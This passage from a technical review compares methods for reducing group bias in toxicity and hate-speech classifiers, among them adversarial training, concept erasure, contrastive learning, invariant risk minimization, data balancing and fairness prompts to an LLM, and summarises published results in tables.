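Both rules classify all four comments correctly. An adversary that receives only the score and divides it at zero predicts the group correctly half the time under either rule. Moving the threshold wouldn't distinguish the rules, because both put the comments in the same order. But under the second rule, the comments nearest the boundary are 1.34 away from it instead of 1, after adjusting for the larger weights. Training therefore favors the second rule, which uses the group.

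The harm appears on new comments. Under the first rule, a harmless comment with a wording score of −0.4 passes whichever group it mentions. Under the second rule, the same comment scores 0.1 if it is about A, so the classifier flags it. If it is about B, it scores −0.9 and passes.

Kumar and colleagues prove the general result under these assumptions:

- The encoder is frozen, and its representation keeps the task features and group features separate.
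- Either set of features is enough to predict its own label perfectly with a linear rule.
- The part that training can change is a linear layer, followed by a linear main head and a linear adversary.
- Group and task label go together among the examples nearest the boundary.

Under the proof's assumptions, there is an encoder that uses group information and has a wider margin on the main task than a clean encoder, while the adversary's accuracy is the same for both. Under one more condition, on how strongly the group features predict the task label near the boundary, this encoder also does better on the combined adversarial objective. A stronger optimizer would not fix this, because the wrong solution scores better on the objective. Real toxicity classifiers don't satisfy all the assumptions, so the proof shows that this can happen but not how often.

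Their experiments relax the assumptions by training RoBERTa on three datasets. Two are the tweet tasks above, with dialect or gender as the protected attribute. In the third, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove is the presence of negation words such as "never". Kumar and colleagues varied how closely the attribute and the task label went together. They measured reliance on the attribute with a spuriousness score:

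ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

Both accuracies cover only the examples where the usual pattern is reversed. For toxicity, these could be harmless comments about a group with a high base rate of toxicity and toxic comments about a group with a low one. If a clean classifier got 80% of them right and the tested one got 60%, the score would be 0.25. Kumar and colleagues got a clean classifier by training on examples with only one value of the attribute.

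On the contradiction task, the adversary lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. On the two tweet tasks, the score was about the same as without an adversary. When adversarial training started from a classifier that did not rely on the negation words, it made the classifier rely on them. This suggests checking whether a classifier that doesn't use group information before adversarial training still doesn't use it afterwards.

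The tweet result is hard to reconcile with the much smaller gaps that Han and colleagues found, since both teams classified happy and sad tweets in AAE and SAE. The teams used different encoders and chose λ by different criteria. Han and colleagues chose it by accuracy and the error gaps, while Kumar and colleagues looked for the value that best removed the attribute. Kumar and colleagues may therefore have missed the settings that made the decisions fairer.

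### What newer encoders have changed

Pretrained encoders such as BERT contain more information about the writer than LSTMs do. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) repeated Elazar and Goldberg's happy-or-sad experiment with BERT. Without adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy on dialect was 31.2 points above chance for BERT, compared with 14.5 points for the LSTM. Fine-tuning BERT on sentiment made dialect easier to recover, raising the attacker's F1 from 74.3 to 81.7, even though the training data were balanced.

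Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues placed a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the two heads, and trained BERT and the scrubber to push the adversary's output towards 50/50. This cut the attacker's advantage to 8.2 points, while sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. They also tried a loss that penalizes the adversary's probability for the correct group. With two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary choose the wrong group, so the group information remained. Iftimie and Zinn's hate speech classifier had the same problem.

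The protection applied mainly to the scrubber's output. The attacker reached an F1 of 69.7 on BERT's output, compared with 58.2 on the scrubber's. A developer who reused BERT alone would therefore bring back much of the dialect information.

They also used a finer measure than accuracy, minimum description length, which reflects how much effort it takes to recover the group. An attacker trains on a growing share of the data and at each stage predicts the next block of group labels. Each label takes −log₂(p) bits to encode, where p is the probability the attacker gave the correct group. With no group information, p is 0.5 and each label takes one bit. At p = 0.8, a label takes only 0.32 bits. A higher total means the information is harder to recover. On the tweets, the total was 65% higher with the scrubber than for BERT fine-tuned without an adversary.

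Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that gradient reversal failed completely with BERT. They fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. The gap in the table is the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference in true positive rates between genders.

| Adversary | Occupation accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on gender | True positive gap |
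| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.1% | 96.9% | 12.3 points |
| Linear | 84.9% | 99.2% | 12.4 points |
| One hidden layer | 84.9% | 99.6% | 12.8 points |

By the end of training, both adversaries performed close to chance, as they would if the method had worked. But new attackers recovered gender almost perfectly, and the classifiers were no less biased than before. Someone developing a toxicity classifier who looked only at the training curves would miss both problems.

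The two BERT studies are hard to compare. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment on biographies, the attacker recovered gender with an F1 of only 62.3 even without an adversary. Their occupation classifier reached an F1 of 99.9, far above Ravfogel and colleagues' 85.1% accuracy, so the experiments must have differed in more than the adversary. Their scrubber lowered the attacker's F1 to 57.1, but they did not measure whether the classifier's errors became more even across genders.

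*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that even methods designed to remove nonlinear information leave some that a suitable classifier can recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that existing nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether they remove the attribute or only make it harder to recover, and proposes an autoencoder with theoretical guarantees under stated conditions. Neither paper concerns toxicity, but both are good reasons to include nonlinear attackers in the test.

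### How well leakage predicts error gaps

A representation with no leakage guarantees demographic parity, but with leakage, the gap between groups can be large or small. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared eight ways of training a classifier on the tweet sentiment and occupation tasks. The table shows five of them. As before, a higher fairness score means smaller gaps in true positive rate between groups.

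| Training method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: attacker | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 61.2 | 87.9% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Sampling adjusted to even out errors | 90.6 | 88.4% | 89.5 | 98.0% |
| Group label added to the representation | 90.1 | 100.0% | 90.4 | 100.0% |
| Representations of the two groups mixed | 88.1 | 54.2% | 84.3 | 76.3% |

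The fourth method deliberately makes the group fully recoverable, and it is about as fair as the adversaries. The last method removes the most group information. It worked well on the tweets, but on the biographies it was slightly less fair than ordinary training.

Across all the methods, the correlation between fairer representations and fairer decisions was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. These figures depend heavily on which methods Shen and colleagues included, and they come from random samples of distributions fitted to only five runs per method. A comparison of many adversarially trained models, without the method that adds group labels, might show a stronger link. The individual cases are better evidence, and they show that a classifier can treat groups fairly equally despite full leakage and that reducing leakage can leave decisions just as unequal.

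Ravfogel and colleagues found the same with a linear erasure method. On fine-tuned BERT, it lowered a linear attacker's accuracy at predicting the group from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap in true positive rates between groups fell only from 12.3 to 11.7 points.

The link between recoverable group information and bias can be stronger on other tasks. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) altered RoBERTa's training data to reduce gender bias, without using an adversary, and used description length to measure how easily an attacker could recover gender. In occupation classification, ease of recovery explained 35% of the variation in the total false positive gap but only 5% in the true positive gap. In coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), it explained 84% and 82%, respectively.

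Other comparisons also find that measures of bias inside a model do not reliably predict bias in its decisions. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) tested 19 language models and found that the two kinds of measure do not necessarily correlate. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) shows that a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how evenly it performs across groups. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Mendelson and Belinkov, which found that reducing a model's reliance on misleading patterns in datasets can make information about those patterns easier to recover. That study did not test information about social groups.

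### When leftover information causes trouble later

Leakage matters more if developers plan to change the main head. Orgad and colleagues froze their encoders and retrained the last layer on the original, biased data. For ordinary RoBERTa, the total false positive gap across occupations was 0.08. Dropping training examples so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women reduced the gap to 0.03, but it returned to 0.08 after retraining. The encoder had kept most of its gender information, and the new last layer used it. When they instead removed names and gendered words from the training text, gender was harder to recover and the gap stayed at 0.06 after retraining.

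Developers can run the same test on a toxicity classifier by freezing the encoder, training a new main head on the original comments without an adversary, and measuring the false positive and true positive gaps again. If the gaps return, the fairness depended on the old head, and any later update to that head could restore the bias.

Passing this test for one task does not guarantee fairness in another. Lechner and colleagues prove that no fixed representation can ensure equalized odds for arbitrary tasks, even if the mix of comments stays the same. An encoder that treats groups evenly when used to detect insults may not when used to detect threats, so developers need to measure the error gaps again for each new use.

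Some developers can test only a model's decisions, because an attacker needs the model's internal representation, which the owners of many large language models don't release. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives this as one reason researchers now use internal tests less, along with the difficulty of choosing which layer of a large model to examine. Developers can measure error rates for each group with only the model's answers and a set of labeled comments.

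## How the adversary compares with other ways to reduce the bias

Three studies have compared adversarial training with other methods on toxicity data, and in each, at least one other method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. One study used comments that mention race, another used tweets grouped by the writer's age, and the third covered both dialect and gender. But all three came from researchers proposing a competing method, and two of them trained only the last layers of the network, which limits what adversarial training can change. The results therefore support trying the other methods more strongly than they support ruling out adversarial training.

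### Null-space projection and contrastive learning

Null-space projection works on a finished encoder. Developers train a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation, delete the direction that it uses, and repeat with new classifiers until they can no longer predict the group. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each representation h becomes

h′ = h − (w · h) w

In the worked example from the section on training, the representation was (1, 2) and the adversary's weights were (0, 1), so the projection would leave (1, 0). The main head's toxicity estimate would drop from 88% to 73%, so developers normally retrain the main head afterwards.

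Contrastive learning instead trains the encoder by comparing comments with one another. In the version that Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, proposed, training pulls comments with the same task label together and pushes comments from the same group apart, so that the groups mix. The loss for comment i is

L(i) = −average over matches p of log [ exp(h_i · h_p / τ) / Σ_q exp(h_i · h_q / τ) ]

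Here q runs over all the other comments in the batch, τ is a constant, and every representation has length 1. The loss is small when the comment is more similar to its matches than to the rest. Shen and colleagues compute it once with matches that share the task label (L_label) and once with matches that share the group (L_group). They then minimize

α · L_tox + β · (L_label − L_group)

For example, suppose a batch contains a harmless comment about group A, a harmless comment about group B and a toxic comment about group A. If the first comment has a similarity of 0.2 to the other harmless comment and 0.8 to the toxic one, and τ is 1, then L_label is 1.04 and L_group is 0.44, a difference of 0.60. With the similarities swapped, the difference would be −0.60. Training lowers this difference, so it moves the first comment towards the other harmless one and away from the toxic one about the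 same group. Unlike adversarial training, this method has no second network to keep in balance with the encoder.

### The writer's age in hate speech

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on the hate speech tweets that Han and colleagues had used to test adversaries with few age labels. The two groups were writers aged 29 or under and writers over 29. The adversarial model used three diverse adversaries. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the differences between the age groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The figures are means ± standard deviations over ten runs.

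| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Linear attacker on age (%) | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 85.04 ± 0.04 | 18.03 ± 0.20 | 62.7 | 1.0× |
| Three diverse adversaries | 84.00 ± 1.39 | 17.34 ± 3.45 | 58.4 | 7.6× |
| Null-space projection | 83.76 ± 0.12 | 13.35 ± 0.46 | 56.8 | |
| Contrastive, trained jointly | 83.56 ± 0.48 | 13.49 ± 1.80 | 52.8 | 1.9× |
| Contrastive, main head trained afterwards | 83.99 ± 0.35 | 14.01 ± 0.70 | 52.8 | 0.6× |

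All the methods lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but the adversaries narrowed the gap by an average of only 0.7 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.1 points, so the adversaries may have had no effect. Null-space projection and contrastive learning each cut the gap by about a quarter, so either would be a better choice on this dataset. The contrastive versions also trained much faster than the adversaries.

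The ranking differed on other tasks. For happy and sad tweets, the adversaries cut the gap between dialects from 40.2 to 30.6 points, while null-space projection cut it to 36.8. Contrastive learning did best, at 13.9 points, and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.8%. For telling nurses from surgeons, the adversaries reduced the gender gap from 16.7 to 10.4 points and contrastive learning reduced it to 4.9, though accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. With all 28 professions, neither the adversaries nor joint contrastive learning narrowed the gap. The contrastive version that trains the main head afterwards cut it from 16.7 to 7.4 points, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 56.6%. Contrastive learning therefore looks strongest on tasks with two labels, such as toxicity.

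### Race mentions on Civil Comments

In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier contrastive methods, including the one by Shen and colleagues, aim in principle for demographic parity. Their own method aims for equalized odds. It uses a slightly altered copy of each comment, for example with words replaced by synonyms or the text translated into German and back.

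Let Z be the representation of a comment, Z′ that of its copy, A the group and Y the toxicity label. The goal is to make I(Z; A | Y) zero, where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In other words, once the label is known, the representation should reveal nothing about the group. Chi and colleagues prove that, when a comment's representation is easy to infer from its copy's representation and its label,

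I(Z; A | Y) ≈ I(Z′; Z | Y) − I(Z′; Z | A, Y)

The first term on the right measures how much the copy reveals about the original when only the label is known, and the second measures how much it reveals when the group is known too. If the representation contains group information, the copy shares it, which makes the first term larger than the second.

The encoder trains on two losses. The first pulls together comments with the same toxicity label. The second, with weight λ, pushes apart comments that share both the label and the group, so that they don't form a separate cluster. In the two-stage version, developers then freeze the encoder and train a main head on it.

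Chi and colleagues tested this with BERT on 42,906 Civil Comments that mention race or ethnicity, comparing those that mention Black people with the rest. About 28% of the comments were toxic. The rivals were null-space projection, a single adversary and three diverse adversaries. Both adversarial methods took the true label into account, so the experiment can't show whether that helped. Chi and colleagues plotted F1 against the sum of the true positive and false positive gaps for several strengths of each method, with five runs per setting:

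- Two-stage contrastive learning reached the highest F1. At an F1 of about .58, it also had a smaller gap than the other methods and more consistent results.
- Null-space projection did better than contrastive learning when F1 was between .62 and .64.
- Both adversarial methods were less stable and consistently did worse than these two.

This is the most relevant comparison for identity mentions, because the adversaries could change all of BERT. However, Chi and colleagues tried only four values of λ for the adversaries. For contrastive learning, they first searched 64 combinations of temperature (τ), batch size and method of altering comments, with four options for each. They selected for classification performance, not fairness, but the adversaries still received less tuning. A later tuning study, cited in *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021), found that both diverse adversaries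 and null-space projection improve with a larger tuning budget.

Null-space projection worked when Chi and colleagues applied it to the version of BERT with the lowest validation loss, but had almost no effect on the version from the last epoch. Developers who already have a trained classifier can still try it with little effort, preferably on several saved versions. Unlike an adversary, the projection has to stay in the classifier after training.

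### Training on the accuracy gap itself

An adversary reduces differences between groups only indirectly. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, train on the difference directly. They compute the classifier's loss separately for each group, giving the rarer toxicity label more weight, and add a penalty:

penalty = (L_A − L_B)²

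They tested the new penalty on the Davidson tweets, with dialect as the protected attribute, and on Civil Comments that mention men or women. They compared it with Xia and colleagues' adversary and an earlier loss designed to equalize how often abuse is missed in each group. Without a penalty, BERT was 88.8% accurate on the tweets, with a 5.9-point accuracy gap between dialects, and 84.7% accurate on the comments, with a 3.9-point gap between genders. All three methods narrowed the gap, but the adversary did worst on both datasets, mainly because it lost the most accuracy. As the adversary's weight increased, overall accuracy and the gap fell by about the same number of points. The new penalty matched the earlier loss in accuracy, and its gaps were 0.9 points smaller on the tweets and 1.5 points smaller on the comments.

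Gupta and colleagues' test put the adversary at a disadvantage in two ways. They froze BERT and trained only the classification layer, although the adversarial method of Xia and colleagues depends on changing the encoder. They also scored every method on the accuracy gap, which their own penalty targets but the adversary does not.

The penalty is not quite the same as the accuracy gap either, because two groups can have the same average loss but different accuracy. Suppose the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 60% for every comment about group A. Its average loss is 0.51 and its accuracy is 100%. For group B, it gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on four-fifths of the comments and 12% on the rest. The average loss is again 0.51, but the accuracy is 80%.

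The accuracy gap is also a poor guide to wrongful flags in the Davidson data. In *Fairly Accurate*, an earlier version of the work, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) count 9,027 AAE tweets, of which only 302 are labelled non-toxic. A classifier that wrongly flagged all 302 would lose 3.3 points of accuracy on AAE. Their results with BERT and a similar penalty, given in percentages, show the effect of shifting weight from overall accuracy to equal accuracy.

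| Goal | Overall accuracy | AAE accuracy | SAE accuracy | AAE false positives | SAE false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy only | 92.0 | 88.1 | 94.3 | 13.3 | 4.6 |
| Both equally | 91.8 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Equal accuracy only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 |

This closes a gap of 6 points and lowers reported accuracy by half a point, but the false positive rates rest on few AAE tweets. The test set has only about 60 harmless ones (a fifth of 302), so the drop from 13.3% to 8.8% is about three tweets, while the rise for SAE is about 20. The accuracies may also be for the training data, because the baseline false positive rates that Kovatchev and colleagues report alongside them match their training figures.

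The second part of the 2025 work is useful whichever method developers choose. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, learns the whole trade-off curve in one training run. Developers can compare the options before extracting the classifier they prefer. Five settings took about 260 minutes this way, compared with about 500 minutes for five separate runs. Gupta and colleagues used the hypernetwork with the adversary's loss as well as their own.

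### Balancing or correcting the training data

Balanced training is the simplest alternative. It either gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label or drops comments from common ones. To even out false positive rates, developers would balance the groups among the harmless comments. With Kovatchev and colleagues' counts for the Davidson data, this means multiplying the weight of each harmless AAE tweet by 6.9 and that of each harmless SAE tweet by 0.54. Dropping tweets instead would leave 302 harmless tweets per dialect and discard 3,559 of the 4,163 harmless tweets, so reweighting looks more practical there.

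Han and colleagues compared data balancing to adversarial training on tasks other than toxicity. To balance the data, they dropped examples until the groups were equal in size within each label. The times in the table are relative to plain training.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Tweets: time | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Biographies: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
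| Plain training | 71.6 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Null-space projection | 68.5 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 81.1 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 109.4 | 81.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Balanced training | 74.0 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.7 |

On the tweets, balancing the training data did about as well as one adversary and took a fraction of the training time. Plain training took 35 seconds, while training with the three adversaries took over an hour. On the biographies, balancing narrowed the gap more than the adversaries did but lost more accuracy, perhaps because it reduced the training set from 257,000 examples to 37,000.

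Results on toxicity data are mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments with several remedies, none of them an adversary. The table gives the summed disparities in error rates for each remedy, as in the first section. The last column shows the average change in the model's probability when they swapped the racial group in a comment.

| Training data | False positives: race | False positives: religion | False negatives: race | False negatives: religion | Change after swap: race |
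| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 30.9 | 3.2 |
| Groups balanced | 0.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 30.3 | 3.8 |
| Groups balanced within each label | 2.4 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 4.4 |
| Copies added with the group swapped | 5.9 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

Balancing the groups within each label roughly halved the false positive disparity between religions, and accuracy on those comments fell only from 85.9% to 85.8%. Balancing the groups without regard to the label doubled the disparity. Adding swapped copies made the model far less sensitive to which race a comment mentions, but its error rates became much less equal across races. Three other remedies, which changed the training procedure instead of the data, had similarly uneven results. Wang and colleagues conclude that no method reduced bias on every measure.

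Balancing and adversarial training both leave wrong labels in place, and the main head still trains on them. Zhou and colleagues instead correct labels automatically according to dialect. This is the more logical remedy for dialect bias if annotators caused much of it, as Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests. But an automatic rule could also clear tweets that really are abusive, so people who know the dialect should check a sample.

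### Looking for patterns that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the fact that the link between a group and toxicity varies from place to place. "Muslim" might be a strong sign of toxicity on one forum and a weak sign on another, while an insult is a strong sign on both. Developers divide the training comments into such environments and train the model to find features that work equally well in all of them. The loss is

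Σ_e [ R_e + λ · (∂R_e / ∂w)² ]

where R_e is the toxicity loss in environment e, and w multiplies all the model's scores and is fixed at 1. The derivative is zero when making every score slightly more or less extreme would not reduce the loss. The penalty therefore grows if the scores are too confident in one environment and too cautious in another.

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested IRM on Civil Comments. They selected the comments so that 80% of those mentioning a group were toxic in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Half the comments in every environment were toxic. The models were logistic regressions on a frozen sentence encoder. In the table, each arrow goes from ordinary training to IRM, and the gap is the average of the false positive and false negative gaps.

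| Group mentioned | Accuracy, training pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern | Gap, reversed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 85.3% → 80.6% | 48.2% → 58.1% | 49.6 → 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7% → 81.1% | 48.6% → 57.0% | 48.8 → 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% → 78.7% | 55.7% → 60.5% | 38.2 → 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% → 80.3% | 63.0% → 62.5% | 26.9 → 25.0 |

The gaps shrank a lot for three of the four groups, but 58% accuracy is not much better than guessing. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that fully ignored the group could reach 80%. They also used the test environment to choose the settings, which favors IRM if it favors either method.

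More worryingly, IRM probably learned to rely on comment length as the pattern that held everywhere. Adragna and colleagues repeated the test with two simple ways of representing a comment, the sum of its word vectors and their average, which differ only in that the sum grows with the comment's length. IRM reached 62.3% accuracy on the reversed pattern with the sum and exactly 50% with the average. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, so a model that relies on it could fail on a site with short posts.

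IRM might suit a company that moderates several quite different forums, since each forum could serve as an environment. Adragna and colleagues did not compare IRM with an adversary, so a company with a single site has little reason to prefer it.

### Teaching the model about identities

In multi-task training, the encoder learns to help a second head predict which identities a comment mentions, which is the opposite of adversarial training. Adragna and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Vaidya, Mai and Ning that learns toxicity and identities together to reduce bias. This could plausibly work because a model that represents identity separately from insult should be less likely to confuse the two. Schäfer and colleagues trained some of their heads this way and saw no clear gain in toxicity F1.

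Giving a model information about the group can also make it more biased, as Han and colleagues found on the happy and sad tweets. They gave a classifier a separate encoder for each dialect, alongside a shared one. When trained on the skewed data, it had a gap of 65.2 points, more than double that of the ordinary classifier. Training the same design on balanced data gave a gap of 13.8 points and an accuracy of 74.9%, both better than with three diverse adversaries. However, the classifier needed each writer's dialect as an input when in use, and websites usually don't have that information. Multi-task training probably carries the same risk on skewed data, so developers who try it should balance the data first.

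### Erasing the group after training

Null-space projection changes a finished representation without retraining the encoder. LEACE, a newer linear method from 2023, does the same. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, LEACE finds the projection with a least-squares method, and neither method protects against nonlinear attackers.

For example, suppose each representation is two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The numbers are always equal for comments about group A and always opposite for comments about group B. If all four combinations are equally common, the average representation is (0, 0) for both groups, and a linear attacker trained with the logistic loss can do no better than give each group a probability of 50% every time. An attacker that multiplies the two numbers identifies the group every time, and a main head with a hidden layer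 could do the same.

Obliviator, the method that the 2026 paper introduces, is meant to remove such nonlinear information too. It measures dependence with

(1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

where K holds the similarity between the representations of every pair of comments, L holds the similarity between their group labels, and H subtracts the averages. The value is high when comments with similar representations tend to belong to the same group. A small network learns to lower this value for the group while keeping the corresponding values high for the task label and the original representation. A second step rearranges the result so that the remaining useful information is easier to find, and the two steps repeat. Obliviator can also run without task labels, in which case only the original representation guides what it keeps.

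The paper reports that Obliviator kept more task performance than rival methods at every level of erasure, and that erasure reduced performance less with representations from more capable language models. Attackers could still partly recover the protected attribute after Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' adversarial scrubbing. Obliviator is therefore a stronger candidate than an adversary if the aim is to keep the group from being recovered. The case for using it to make toxicity decisions fairer is weaker, because hiding the group doesn't reliably even out errors across groups, as Ravfogel and colleagues found with linear erasure.

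### Explanations and large language models

Another approach penalizes a model for relying on identity words. It uses explanation methods that score how much each word contributed to a prediction, such as deleting the word and measuring how the output changes. Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of these methods on hate speech detection. The best variants reliably identified predictions that would change if the comment mentioned a different group, and did so better than an LLM's judgments. The scores also helped reduce bias when used in training, but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. This approach needs a list of identity words instead of group labels for every comment. It is less suitable for dialect, because dialect runs through a whole sentence.

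When an LLM is the moderator, the simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a definition of hate speech and asked whether each comment fitted it. They then tried adding examples or one of two prompts meant to make the model fairer. Each cell gives the results for race, gender and religion, in that order, and the disparities are again sums.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | False positive disparity | False negative disparity |
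| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 69.6 / 79.8 / 77.5 | 7.1 / 1.4 / 21.1 | 13.3 / 3.7 / 5.2 |
| With examples | 70.2 / 80.7 / 79.5 | 10.0 / 2.5 / 19.3 | 11.9 / 9.2 / 5.6 |
| "Fairness imagination" | 71.2 / 80.4 / 80.8 | 4.0 / 2.1 / 10.5 | 11.6 / 9.2 / 4.3 |
| "Fairness instruction" | 70.4 / 79.8 / 80.5 | 4.3 / 0.4 / 4.7 | 11.1 / 5.2 / 5.1 |

The fairness instruction reduced the false positive disparity for race, gender and, most of all, religion, without lowering accuracy. It worsened only one disparity in the table, the one between genders in missed hate speech. Adding examples helped less and raised the false positive disparity for race and gender.

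Even with the instruction, the LLM was 5 to 8 points less accurate than the fine-tuned BERT, but the share of hate speech it missed varied much less across religions, with a disparity of 5.1 compared with BERT's 30.9. Larger LLMs may respond differently to the same prompts, and the experiment did not cover dialect, where Törnberg found a consistent bias. Developers who can only prompt a model cannot train it against an adversary, so a fairness instruction is the natural first thing for them to test.

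### Choosing a method

The table below gives results on toxicity data only, in percentages and percentage points. The first three rows come from the same experiment and can be compared directly. The other rows use different data and different definitions of the gap.

| Method | Data needed, besides toxicity labels | Accuracy | Gap | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three diverse adversaries (Shen and colleagues, age) | Group labels, possibly for only some comments | 85.0 → 84.0 | 18.0 → 17.3 | Gap varied between runs by 3.5 points (standard deviation) |
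| Null-space projection (Shen and colleagues, age) | Group labels | 85.0 → 83.8 | 18.0 → 13.4 | Varied by 0.5 points, but depends on which saved encoder is used |
| Contrastive learning, joint (Shen and colleagues, age) | Group labels | 85.0 → 83.6 | 18.0 → 13.5 | Varied by 1.8 points |
| Penalty on the accuracy gap (Kovatchev and colleagues, dialect) | Group labels | 92.0 → 91.5 | 6.1 → 0.1 (accuracy) | |
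| Balancing within each label (Wang and colleagues, religion) | Group labels and enough harmless comments per group | 85.9 → 85.8 | 5.8 → 3.1 (false positives) | |
| Correcting labels by dialect | Dialect estimates and a checked sample | | | |
| IRM (Adragna and colleagues, mentions of Black people) | Environments where the link between group and toxicity differs | 85.3 → 80.6 on the training pattern, 48.2 → 58.1 on the reversed one | 49.6 → 29.8 (reversed pattern) | Gap varied by 5.3 points |
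| Multi-task training | Identity labels | | | |
| LEACE | Group labels | | | |
| Obliviator | Group labels | | | |
| Penalty on identity words | A list of identity words | | | |
| Fairness instruction to an LLM (Wang and colleagues, religion) | None | 77.5 → 80.5 | 21.1 → 4.7 (false positives) | |
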